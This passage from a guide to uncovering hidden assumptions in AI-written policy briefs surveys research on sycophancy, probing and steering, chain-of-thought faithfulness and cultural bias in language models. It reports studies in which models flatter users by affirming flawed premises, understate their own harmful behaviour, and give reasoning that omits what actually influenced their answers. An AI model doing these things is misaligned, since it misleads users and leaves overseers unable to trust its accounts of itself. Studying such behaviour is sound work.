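The reference lists may themselves be incomplete. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the 111 assumptions that GPT-4o had listed for the new tasks and removed two as invalid, leaving 109. This check showed that most of the listed assumptions were valid, but it did not measure how many GPT-4o had missed, and nobody checked the lists for the other 150 tasks by hand. The combined models' recall of 0.823 therefore means that they found 82 per cent of the assumptions on the reference lists. If GPT-4o overlooked an assumption,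 the other models were not penalised for missing it too, and finding it could lower their precision.

### Assumptions about the person asking

A model's answer also depends on what it assumes about the user, such as whether they want criticism or reassurance. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to state these assumptions, a method they call Verbalized Assumptions. They wanted to explain sycophancy, models' tendency to affirm what users say or do even when the users are wrong.

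The model was asked for its assumptions about the user in two ways. In the open version, it had to "infer your top three possible mental models of User A" and give each a probability. In the fixed-field version, it gave a score from 0 to 1 to each of nine descriptions, such as that the user is seeking information, is seeking emotional support or is right. When the prompts were about personal dilemmas and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open answers.

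Human judgements modestly supported this. Annotators saw a model's first, fifth and tenth most likely guesses about a user and chose the best. They picked the first guess more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers then looked for the stated assumptions inside a model. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that tries to read some property from them:

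predicted score = v · h + b

h is the average hidden state for the prompt, and training finds the direction v and the constant b that best reproduce the scores the models had output. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached 0.81 to 0.85 at distinguishing high scores from low ones on new prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. So the researchers also *steered* the model, adding a multiple of v to the hidden states while it wrote:

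h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative α weakens it. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user is seeking emotional support" made the answers more validating, while strengthening "the user is seeking information" made them less validating. So the stated assumptions are related to something inside the model that affects its answers. However, strengthening "the user is seeking objectivity" unexpectedly made answers more hedged and vague.

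Cheng and colleagues warn that the probes may have picked up features of language that merely correlate with an assumption, and they don't claim to have found beliefs. Another reason for caution is that probes in Llama also worked when trained on scores from GPT-4o or Gemini. Llama's hidden states can't contain GPT-4o's own assumptions about a user, so the scores must partly reflect what any capable reader would infer from the prompt.

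Of the nine assumptions, the most relevant to policy work is that the user is right. Models that gave it a higher score were more likely to accept a flawed premise in the user's message (correlation 0.47). If an official asks how to expand a contributory pension, a reviewer can ask the model which parts of the request it accepted without checking.

Asking for assumptions can also change the answer. When Cheng and colleagues had models fill in the scores before responding, the responses sometimes became more sycophantic. It is therefore safer to finish the brief first and then ask for its assumptions in a separate conversation.

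### What models act on but do not state

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can describe their own behaviour. They asked 12 models to predict how they would act in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the actual test questions. But the models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated just as well with their own behaviour (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated better (0.35). The largest models had no clear advantage over smaller ones.

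The models also flattered themselves. On harmful behaviours, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Asking a model "Do you tend to assume a Western household?" is therefore a poor way to find its assumptions. A model is better able to answer questions about a finished brief, because the evidence is in the text. But there is little reason to expect the model that wrote the brief to find the assumptions in it better than another model would. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a separate model the record of a model's past behaviour, it predicted that behaviour better than the model itself did with the same record (0.28 against 0.19). A user with access to two models can write the brief with one and search it for assumptions with the other.

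A much simpler task shows that a model's description of its answers may not match them. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points from an unknown curve and asked for its height at other positions, using a separate prompt for each. The answers often formed a smooth shape, such as a rising line. But when asked for the shape in words, the model chose "unclear" in some trials with a roughly rising line, and in another it chose a falling line when the points were rising. These are selected examples without a failure rate, so they show that the mismatch occurs but not how often. A policy equivalent would be a model that produces ten household budgets in separate conversations, all for a couple with two children, and then reports that it has no typical household in mind.

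A model's reasoning sometimes mentions a problem that its answer leaves out. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave six models pictures with instructions that contained an unstated flaw, such as telling a robot to put away "the computer" when there were several on the desk. When prompted to reason first, GPT-4o identified the flaw in 40.9 per cent of its reasoning texts but only 17.7 per cent of its final answers. OpenAI's o3 had a gap of 14.5 percentage points. Four smaller open models had almost no gap, because they usually missed the flaw in both places. These were image tasks with older models, but the result still supports reading the reasoning when the software displays it.

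The models did much better when asked about a flaw directly. Without such a question, o3 identified 31 per cent of the flaws, but it correctly answered 83 per cent of yes-or-no questions about them, where guessing would have scored about half. This supports using fixed fields. A model may never mention that the Ghana brief assumes regular wages, yet answer correctly when the user asks how the people in it earn their living.

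Yan and colleagues got their best results by requiring the model to ask a clarifying question, which brought o3 above 94 per cent and GPT-4o above 96. Every task in the test was flawed, so needless questions carried no penalty. Clarifying questions did worst in Wu's study, but the two studies measured different things. A question before the work starts can reveal that "support" might mean money or care, whereas the reader of a finished brief needs to know which meaning it uses.

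Even a model's full written reasoning may not contain everything that influenced its answer. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the answer changes to B and the reasoning doesn't mention the remark, the reasoning is incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews studies of this kind. One study, which tested only hints about the user's opinion, found that three models trained to reason before answering disclosed such influences much more reliably than ordinary models. Another found that reasoning can appear faithful while omitting key factors.

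*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different arguments each time. For example, it might agree that a tax-funded pension costs more than a contributory one, and also that it costs less. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. Influences that the reasoning leaves out are called *unverbalised influences*, and some researchers now search for them automatically by changing details of the prompt.

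Bias tests show a similar gap between what models state and what they do. Bai and colleagues, in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), adapted a psychological test that measures how strongly people associate social groups with other ideas. In one version, the model receives a mixed list of words about careers and family, together with two names such as Ben and Julia, and assigns one of the names to each word. The score is:

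share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

Models that showed little bias when asked directly still produced stereotyped pairings. A fully stereotyped answer scores 1 and an even split scores 0. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) reports that the original study found significant bias on 15 of its 21 stereotypes.

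Asking a model to reconsider its answer can help reveal bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) tests its title question as a follow-up prompt. When asked, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in associations it had just produced.

Reasoning before answering helps some models too. Apsel and Jones repeated the test on those 15 stereotypes with reasoning on and off. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. For OpenAI, they compared two different models, GPT-4.1, which scored 0.41, and the reasoning model o3, which scored 0.13. Other differences between the two may explain part of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant change.

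They also tested neutral words with good or bad associations, such as "cause", which often appears near words like "damage" and "illness". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, possibly because it helps mainly with stereotypes that developers have trained models to avoid. If so, it may do little to reduce the assumption that a typical household has two parents and their children, which few people would recognise as a stereotype.

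### Estimating how many assumptions are missing

A reviewer with two separate lists can estimate how many assumptions are on neither list. The method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. Researchers catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the population.

Suppose one model finds 12 assumptions in a brief, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. The second list contains 6 of the first list's 12 items, which suggests that it catches about half of what is there. Its 10 items would then be half of the total:

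estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

About four assumptions would still be missing. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. The estimated total would be 24 if the lists shared five items and about 17 if they shared seven.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that an item's presence on one makes it no more likely to be on the other, and that every assumption is about equally easy to find. Neither condition is likely to hold for two language models that learned from much of the same text.

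Suppose the brief contains 30 assumptions, and neither model can detect 10 of them because both treat a small household and a separate home as normal. Both lists can then draw only on the other 20. They could still have 12 and 10 items with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 20, because assumptions that neither model can detect don't affect the calculation.

The estimate can be too low even if both models could find every assumption. Suppose there are 40 assumptions, of which 5 are so obvious that both models always list them. The first model also finds 7 of the other 35, and the second finds 5 of those 35. By chance, about one of these would appear on both lists (7 × 5 / 35 = 1). The lists again have 12 and 10 items with 6 in common, so the estimate is 20, half the true number.

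Wu's results allow a rough check of capture-recapture, because the reference lists contain 676 assumptions in total. Qwen-32B found about 509, DeepSeek found about 495, and about 422 were common to both. Capture-recapture therefore estimates a total of 509 × 495 / 422, or about 597. Together the models found about 579, so the estimate implies that they missed only 18, when they actually missed 97. Wu's figures are based on matching items by category, which may exaggerate the overlap, but one would also expect an underestimate if the models overlook the same assumptions.

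Other mistakes push the estimate up. If a reviewer fails to see that two differently worded items mean the same thing, they count too few shared items. With 4 shared items instead of 6, the estimate rises from 20 to 30. Items that a model has invented also raise the estimate. The reviewer should remove false items and match the rest by meaning before calculating the estimate.

A large gap between the estimate and the number found is a good reason to keep looking, but a small gap is much weaker evidence that the list is nearly complete. No calculation can count assumptions that nobody making a list could have thought of. Pooling the lists helps either way. In Wu's study, keeping every item from either model raised recall from 0.753 for the better model alone to 0.857, with some loss of precision. The second list is likely to add more if it comes from a person who knows the setting, such as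 a market trader in Kumasi who supports her mother, because she is less likely to miss the same assumptions as the model.

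## Why no list is complete, and when to stop adding to it

Pooling the lists of two models and a market trader gives a longer list, and a better model would miss less than the ones Wu tested. But several older arguments from philosophy and computer science suggest that the list would still have gaps, however good the model and however patient the trader. People draw three different conclusions from these arguments:

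- no list of assumptions is complete;
- some assumptions cannot be stated at all;
- lists of assumptions are useless.

The arguments support the first conclusion. They also give some support to the second, though less than they seem to, and they do not establish the third.

### Carroll's tortoise

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, has Achilles copy a small piece of Euclid into a notebook:

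- **A:** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** The two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to make him accept Z by logic alone. Achilles asks him to grant another premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants it but points out that he could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. Achilles therefore needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The same problem then requires E, and so on. Months later, the tortoise has counted 1,001 steps, with several million still to come.

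The usual lesson, which Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* also draws, is that reasoning needs rules of inference as well as premises, and somebody has to apply those rules. If we write a rule down as another premise, we need a further rule to get from the premises to the conclusion, so a list that had to include every step of the reasoning would never end.

But D and E add nothing about triangles. Nobody could reasonably accept A and B and reject C, so C isn't an implicit assumption in the sense used here. The best reply to the tortoise is to stop adding premises and draw the conclusion.

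In a policy brief, the equivalent of C is often open to doubt. The Ghana brief's argument is that older people lack income (A) and contributory pensions provide it (B), so Ghana should expand its contributory scheme (Z). A supporter of tax-funded pensions could accept A and B but deny that Z follows. It is therefore worth listing the step from A and B to Z once, without adding the tortoise's next entry.

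### Searle's Background

The philosopher John Searle began a different line of argument in *Literal meaning* (1978). In his view, the word "cut" has the same meaning in "Bill cut the grass" and "Sally cut the cake", yet someone asked to cut a cake who ran a lawnmower over it would have misunderstood. A customer who orders steak and fried potatoes in a restaurant won't be satisfied if the steak is delivered to their house encased in concrete. Adding "not in concrete" to the order wouldn't help much, because the steak could also arrive frozen or days late. Searle concludes that the meaning of a sentence determines what would satisfy it only given background assumptions and practices that are not part of that meaning.

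The entries on an assumptions list are sentences too. "Nine in ten employers pay contributions in full and on time" depends on the reader knowing what counts as paying, and an entry explaining that would depend on further background assumptions. So the argument supports the claim that no list is complete. Unlike the tortoise's premises, some of these background assumptions matter for policy. For example, a fund might count a pension as paid when the money reaches an office a day's journey from the pensioner's village.

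None of this shows that any particular assumption is impossible to state. Once somebody has thought of the concrete, they can exclude it in five words. People can write down any whole number but not all of them, and the same may be true of assumptions.

Searle also made the stronger claim that anyone who traces how one belief depends on others will eventually reach abilities that are not beliefs, such as knowing how to order a meal. According to Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, the philosopher Peter Winch drew from Carroll the related lesson that learning to infer means learning to do something, and that no set of written rules can sum up a human activity. For instance, the treasurer of a savings group may know when to let a member pay late without being able to state the rule.

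Beyer (1997) found Searle's arguments for this claim unconvincing as an account of the logic of thought. He concluded that the Background is better understood as whatever has to be in place in the brain for people to think at all, and noted that Searle had come to the same view. If so, a list of assumptions is no more missing an entry for a reader's ability to understand "pay" than it is for their eyesight. An analyst can also list an ability without being able to describe how it works. For example, an entry could read "Treasurers can tell which late payers will catch up", which may be false.

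### The frame problem

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a related difficulty in 1969, while working out how a computer could reason about plans. One of their examples was a proof that a person can talk to somebody by looking up their number and dialling it. The premises included that the person has a telephone. The proof still failed, because nothing guaranteed that the person would have the telephone *after* looking up the number, so McCarthy and Hayes had to add this. With n actions and m facts that might change, a plan could need as many as

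n × m

statements about what stays the same. The Ghana brief proposes about four actions, so if 50 facts about the country matter to the plan, that makes up to 200 statements, such as "after the deduction rises, children still send money to their parents".

*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* distinguishes this technical problem from a later philosophical one. The philosophical problem is, roughly, to explain how anyone knows which facts to check after a change without checking them all.

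Two hundred statements is a long list, but a finite one. The list becomes endless when somebody tries to include everything that could go wrong, because however many exceptions the premises exclude, somebody can think of another. McCarthy and Hayes noted that the page could be missing from the phone book, the caller could be blind, or the phone system could be out of order.

They tentatively suggested using defaults. A program would record what each action changes and presume that everything else stays the same. It would also presume that dialling normally leads to a conversation, unless it had a reason to think otherwise. This is also the best defence of lists, because "nothing else relevant changes" covers any number of facts in one line. A list ending with that line is complete in a sense, but its readers still don't know what to worry about. They wouldn't learn from it that employers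 in Ghana might take workers off the books to avoid the higher deduction, or that children might send less money home once their parents have a pension.

### Collingwood's absolute presuppositions

The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood examined presuppositions through the questions they give rise to. Someone who asks "What is that thing for?" presupposes that it is for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) explains that a presupposition is *relative* if it can also be the answer to another question, and *absolute* if it gives rise to questions but is never an answer to one.

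A doctor who gives aspirin to make a patient sweat relies on the relative presupposition that aspirin has this effect, which future research could overturn. The doctor also relies on an absolute presupposition, that a cause is something people can produce or prevent in order to control its effect. Without this idea there would be no practice of medicine, so no medical trial could test it. Collingwood thought it was nonsense to ask whether an absolute presupposition is true or what evidence there is for it.

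Policy analysts share the doctor's idea of a cause. In another of Collingwood's examples, a car stops on a steep hill. A passing physicist explains that climbing takes more power than driving on level ground. A man from the Automobile Association holds up a loose cable and says that the engine is running on three cylinders. The cable is the useful answer for the driver, but Collingwood adds that the hill would be the right answer for someone who could flatten hills by stamping on them. Officials in a pensions ministry likewise tend to look for the causes of poverty in old age among the things the ministry can change.

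Collingwood held that every question involves a presupposition, so the questions used to make a list of assumptions bring in assumptions of their own. *An Emendation of R. G. Collingwood's Doctrine of Absolute Presuppositions* (Ketner, 1973) gives the example of an archaeologist who asks whether a mark means "man" and so takes for granted that it means something. Similarly, asking "What does this brief assume about households?" takes for granted that households are the right thing to ask about. Collingwood's chain of questions stops at an absolute presupposition, so it isn't an endless regress like the tortoise's.

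Absolute presuppositions can be stated. Collingwood stated several himself, and thought that finding them was the proper work of metaphysics. On his account, a statement is a presupposition because of the role it plays, not its content. An analyst can therefore write down "poverty in old age has causes that a ministry can change", and somebody else can treat it as an open question. Ketner argues that absolute presuppositions are simply beliefs with a particular function, though scholars still disagree about this. Michael Beaney argued in 2005 that an absolute presupposition contains a proposition, and *Collingwood's Absolute Presuppositions and their Non-propositionality* disputes that. Either way, an analyst can declare some assumptions that no further study of pensions would test.

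### The list shares its vocabulary with the text

Framing is partly a choice of what to mention, and whoever lists a text's assumptions makes that choice again, usually in the same terms as the text. Someone who read only the Ghana list would already think of old age as a matter of money. Fifty more entries on interest rates, wages and administrative costs would still not cover the daughter who cooks for her father. An entry on average household size would leave the idea of a household unexamined.

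A long list can therefore cover very little. Someone who starts by asking whom an old woman turns to when she is ill will use different words from an economist and write a different list. That list will be selective too, so the two together will still have gaps, but probably fewer than two economists' lists would.

These arguments don't show that lists of assumptions are useless. A shopping list that says "bread, milk" leaves out the assumption that the shop will be open, and it still works on most days. To show that lists are useless, someone would have to show that the omitted assumptions usually matter as much as the included ones, or that readers do no better with a list than without one. The arguments above treat all assumptions alike, so they don't show how much the omitted ones matter.

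### Assumption-based planning

Planners have to tell these apart. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND developed for the US Army. They accept that planners can never know when they have found every assumption, and think it matters more to spend time on the most important ones. The method starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

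1. Identify the *important* assumptions, whose failure would lead to significant changes in the plan.
2. Find out which of them are *vulnerable*, meaning that a plausible event could overturn them within the period the plan covers.
3. Define *signposts*, events or thresholds that would show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Define *shaping actions*, which help an assumption to hold, or to fail if that would be better.
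5. Define *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

An assumption is "important" here if its failure would change how the Army operates. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and it had spent a great deal preparing to do so. But that assumption was not important in this sense, because the Army would operate the same way if it had to fight alone in some conflict. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was important, because its proposed way of fighting depended on them.

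Dewar and colleagues recommend looking for assumptions in statements that express a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is more revealing than a promise to produce the best soldiers, since no army would choose otherwise. In the Ghana brief, "expanding its contributory pension scheme" expresses such a choice.

They examined a draft of the Army's future doctrine with its writers, and together they agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. They published nine as examples, and later judged that only the implicit ones were arguably important. The Ghana list similarly includes assumptions that matter little.

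Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, renames important assumptions "load-bearing". Its example is a person who plans a romantic dinner at a seafood restaurant without asking whether the guest likes seafood. Dewar writes that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them unstated and most of them harmless.

The evidence for the method comes mainly from its developers' own experience. According to Dewar, applying it typically reveals at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturer's head of planning seemed surprised to hear that the company's plans relied on the economic boom continuing. The downturn came before the company had fully considered the possibility. Dewar and colleagues conceded in 1993 that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning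 method works.

### A stopping rule for a brief

The first two steps can be turned into a rule for policy briefs:

An assumption belongs on the list if it passes two tests. The first is that its failure would change the recommendation, who benefits or which body is in charge. The second is that someone can describe a realistic way for it to be wrong while the plan is in force. The search can stop when two new readers in a row, at least one of them from the group the plan is meant to serve, find nothing to add that passes both tests.

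The two tests come from assumption-based planning. The number of readers depends on the budget, but a plan that affects millions of people should have more than two.

Dewar and colleagues' approach needs two adjustments for policy briefs. They define assumptions as being about the future, but an assumption in a brief may already be false. No event can overturn a value such as living independently, so for values the second test becomes whether many of the people concerned would reject them.

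| Assumption in the Ghana brief | Would its failure change the plan? | Could it realistically be wrong? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most workers are on a payroll | Yes, the fund could not collect | It already is | Change the plan |
| A typical household is a couple and their children | Yes, other relatives would bear the cost | Yes | Keep, and check household data |
| Older people want to live independently | Yes, money might go to carers or extra rooms | Many may disagree | Keep, and ask them |
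| Social protection keeps its share of spending | Yes, the top-up might go | Yes, in a single budget | Keep |
| Nine in ten employers pay in full and on time | Yes, the fund would need another way to collect | Yes | Keep |
| Growth and inflation follow the forecasts | Usually not, only the amounts | Yes | Move to the notes on costs |
| The number of people over 60 follows the projection | Only the amounts | Not by much, since they are all adults already | Move to the notes on costs |
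| Ghana still has a government that collects taxes | Yes | Hardly | Leave out |

The payroll assumption passes both tests so clearly that it doesn't belong on a list. Declaring an assumption that the author knows is false doesn't fix the plan.

Growth would matter if it were low enough for the government to drop the top-up. Stating the minimum growth needed to avoid that (for example, "growth averages at least 2 per cent") is then more useful than stating the forecast of 5 per cent.

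Suppose the author rewrites the brief so that market traders can join the scheme and pay in small amounts. This removes the payroll assumption but adds a new one, that traders will keep paying when no employer deducts the money. Dewar warns that planning often creates new assumptions, so the author has to apply the rule again to the new version. The remaining steps help with the assumptions that stay on the list. A signpost could be that fewer than half of the traders who joined are still paying after a year. Letting traders pay by phone on market days would be a shaping action, and working out the cost of a small tax-funded pension in advance would be a hedging action.

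The rule also keeps the list short. Dewar and colleagues say that there is no firm limit but that 2,000 assumptions are clearly too many, which is a judgement rather than a measurement of what readers can take in. If a minister's adviser needs three minutes per entry, four entries take 12 minutes and 60 take three hours. The adviser will skim the 60 and may give inflation as much thought as independent living.

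However, Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to include an assumption when in doubt, and to remove important ones only if the people in charge agree. An author can satisfy both concerns by keeping a long working list, with a reason beside each rejected entry, and attaching only the short list to the brief.

### Who decides what is plausible

The second test is the weak point. Dewar's book opens with a group of American officers who met in 1940 to imagine how a war might start. One correctly suggested a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, but the others dismissed it as too unlikely to consider. This mistake is more likely with assumptions about families and work, because the upbringing that stops an author from noticing an assumption also makes its failure seem far-fetched.

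Take the pension that starts at 60, which assumes that people can prove their age. An official who has always had a birth certificate may cross this out as too obvious to mention, while a woman whose parents never registered her birth would put it near the top. When a list is too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking its entries by risk:

risk = importance × probability of failure

Suppose both people rate the importance of proof of age at 9 out of 10. The official puts the probability of failure at 0.05, which gives a risk of 0.45, and the woman puts it at 0.6, which gives 5.4. If inflation has an importance of 2 and a probability of 0.5, its risk is 1. Inflation then ranks above proof of age on the official's list and below it on the woman's. Both use the same formula, so it can't show which of them is right.

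Dewar and colleagues' partial answer is that knowledge of an organisation is crucial for finding its assumptions, but outsiders may be better at imagining what could overturn them. For the Army project, they asked people to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. Each person could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's new role. The aim was to stop people from simply extending current trends. But all 16 participants worked at RAND, and almost half were serving officers, so they were only partly outsiders.

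The exercise would suit the Ghana brief if the participants were more varied. A pension official, a farmer and a woman who looks after her mother could each imagine it is ten years later and write down ten questions they would ask before judging whether the scheme had worked. The official might ask how many people have joined. The carer might ask whether anyone is at home with her mother during the day, which nobody who had read only the brief would think to ask.

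Replacing "Could this fail?" with "Has this ever failed for anyone here?" also helps, because people can answer the second question from memory or records, and it depends less on what the author finds easy to imagine. An author can invite readers to add to the finished list with the caveat Dewar recommends: "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." Dewar reports that some of the most critical implicit assumptions come to light when a newcomer reads the list and adds something that seemed too obvious to include.

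## Which cultural defaults to expect from current models

A reviewer who has no newcomer to ask can still use several studies of which countries and values language models lean towards when a prompt doesn't specify them. The results suggest which assumptions to look for first, though they can't show that a particular brief contains them. The most dependable findings are that models' advice in English favours personal choice over family duty, and that models draw on a few large or rich countries far more than on the rest. The exact scores are much less dependable.

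### Comparisons with values surveys

In the World Values Survey, people in many countries answer the same questions about family, religion, work and politics. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered 66 countries or regions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) lists Nigeria but not Ghana, so anyone comparing a model with Ghanaian opinion has to use data from an older wave or a neighbouring country.

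The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed answers to such surveys into a map with two axes. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and personal choice. The other runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. Researchers can place a model on the map by asking it the same questions.

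Suppose a model is at 1.5 on self-expression and 1.0 on secular values, and a country is at −0.5 and −1.0. The distance between them is:

√((1.5 − (−0.5))² + (1.0 − (−1.0))²) = √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83

The distance doesn't include a direction. A country at 3.5 and 3.0 would also be 2.83 from the model, but its people's answers would be more secular and place more value on self-expression than the model's.

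Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers to questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Tao and colleagues (2024) compared versions of GPT with survey averages. According to the web page *cultural bias in language models*, ChatGPT's answers were close to those of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the GPT models leaned consistently towards self-expression but varied considerably on the secular axis.

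*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gives similar results for newer models. The table shows how far two models' answers were from six countries when the prompt named no culture. The study uses its own distance scale, so these figures aren't comparable with the 2.83 above.

| Model | US | France | India | Iran | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 | 205 | 187 | 202 | 237 | 255 |
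| DeepSeek V3.1 | 52 | 153 | 168 | 154 | 258 | 252 |

"American" describes these results better than "Western", because France was about as far from both models as Iran was. The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was further from China than from any other country in the table. None of the six countries is African.

A model can also seem close to a country just because it gives moderate answers to everything, which puts it nearest to whichever countries have moderate averages. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' answers for different countries were nearly all close together, near the middle of most scales.

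### An audit of personal advice

Most users ask models for help rather than for the opinions that surveys collect. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?" In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need regular support. The hypothetical users came from ten countries.

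For nine of the countries, each model received each dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. That makes 9 × 3 × 10 × 3 = 810 answers. Plain English prompts for the US added another 30, for a total of 840.

The scoring had three steps:

1. Two other language models rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their ratings.
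2. For each dilemma and country, he took the national average on a related question in the World Values Survey and rescaled it to run from 1 to 5.
3. He subtracted the survey score from the advice score, so that a positive gap means advice more individualist than local opinion.

For the dilemma about an arranged marriage, for example, Nigeria's survey score was 1.00 and Japan's was 5.00, so advice rated 4 would count as +3 for Nigeria and −1 for Japan.

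The average gap was +0.76. It was larger for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) than for Gemini (+0.46). Among countries, Nigeria had the largest gap (+1.85) and Japan had the only negative one (−0.43).

The country results depend heavily on the survey scores. Advice averaged about 3.9 for Nigerian users and about 3.7 for Japanese users, while survey scores averaged roughly 2 for Nigeria and 4.1 for Japan. The survey scores therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the two countries' gaps between advice and survey scores. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models' advice reflects an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded. But when users wrote in English and named their country, the advice for Japan scored 3.50, the same as the advice for China and Mexico.

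The survey scores have problems. Japan's was 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so advice on those could never count as too individualist, and it could hardly count as too collectivist for Nigeria, which scored 1.00 or 1.09 on the same four. A national average at the end of the scale would mean everybody in the country gave the same extreme answer, so the rescaling probably stretched the differences between countries. Some survey questions also match their dilemmas only loosely. The audit compares advice about seeing a therapist with answers about religion, and the item number it gives for attitudes to authority appears to belong to a question about confidence in the government.

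The advice scores do not depend on any of this. When the prompt was in English and named no country, the advice averaged 4.23 out of 5. One of the two judges also rated how strongly the answers stressed personal autonomy, which averaged about 4.6, and family, which averaged about 2.8. The judges were language models, though, and may share the leaning they were measuring. Their scores agreed only moderately (correlation 0.575).

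When a user wanted to challenge a manager's bad decision, the models tended to recommend caution and deference, so their advice wasn't individualist on every subject.

### When the prompt names no country

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested which countries models default to. It put 1,320 questions about subjects such as food, family and politics to eight models in 24 languages. A typical prompt asked what values shape family life "in region/place" and told the model to choose the place itself. Another model then identified the countries in each answer.

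The language of the prompt mattered most. Depending on the model, 43 to 78 per cent of answers concerned a country where the prompt's language is official. Results for older models were different. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2024) reported that GPT models often gave answers from English-speaking culture to people who wrote in other languages. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which even Arabic models favoured Western cultural references over Arab ones.

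Excluding countries where the prompt's language is spoken, Japan was the most-mentioned country for five models, tied with the US for one and second to the US for two. Even in English, the models mentioned Japan more often than the US (2,893 times against 2,028). The instruction to choose a place may partly explain this. A model that has to pick somewhere to illustrate traditional dances may choose Japan because it makes a vivid example, without assuming that the user lives there. The US was ahead on economic questions, which are closer to policy work.

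English is also Ghana's official language, but the models rarely referred to Ghana in English. They made 3,223 references in English to countries where English is official, and 3,046 of these were to the US, India and the UK. If the counts don't overlap, that leaves about 180 for Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Australia and the rest combined.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, without telling them to choose a country. In languages other than English, 50 per cent of responses included the American answer, compared with the 26 per cent expected from chance overlap between countries. The most common pattern, in 17.5 per cent of responses, was to give a correct local answer and add the American one. In 6.5 per cent, the American answer replaced the local one. *Which Institutional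 Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found a similar default for institutions. When models had to choose an institutional framework, 74.5 per cent of responses to English prompts adopted a US one.

The excess of American answers was much smaller on questions about leisure and culture, at 7 percentage points. On those subjects, models instead favoured larger countries over smaller ones that share their language. A French prompt about Mali may well produce an answer about France, which a reviewer looking only for American assumptions could miss.

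Multiple-choice tests show which cultures models pass over. Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCo*, gave six models 304 everyday questions about food, family and leisure. Each had four answers from different cultures, all equally valid. Because some cultures appeared more often than others, the researchers calculated each culture's share as follows:

share = (times chosen ÷ times offered) ÷ (sum of the same ratio for all 12 cultures)

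British answers made up 18.2 per cent of the models' choices and US answers 17.0 per cent, while Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian answers made up 3.0 per cent each. An even split would give each culture 8.3 per cent. The models chose the British answer roughly 55 per cent of the time when it was available and the Northern Nigerian answer roughly 9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Adding a short fact about the culture behind each answer made almost no difference.

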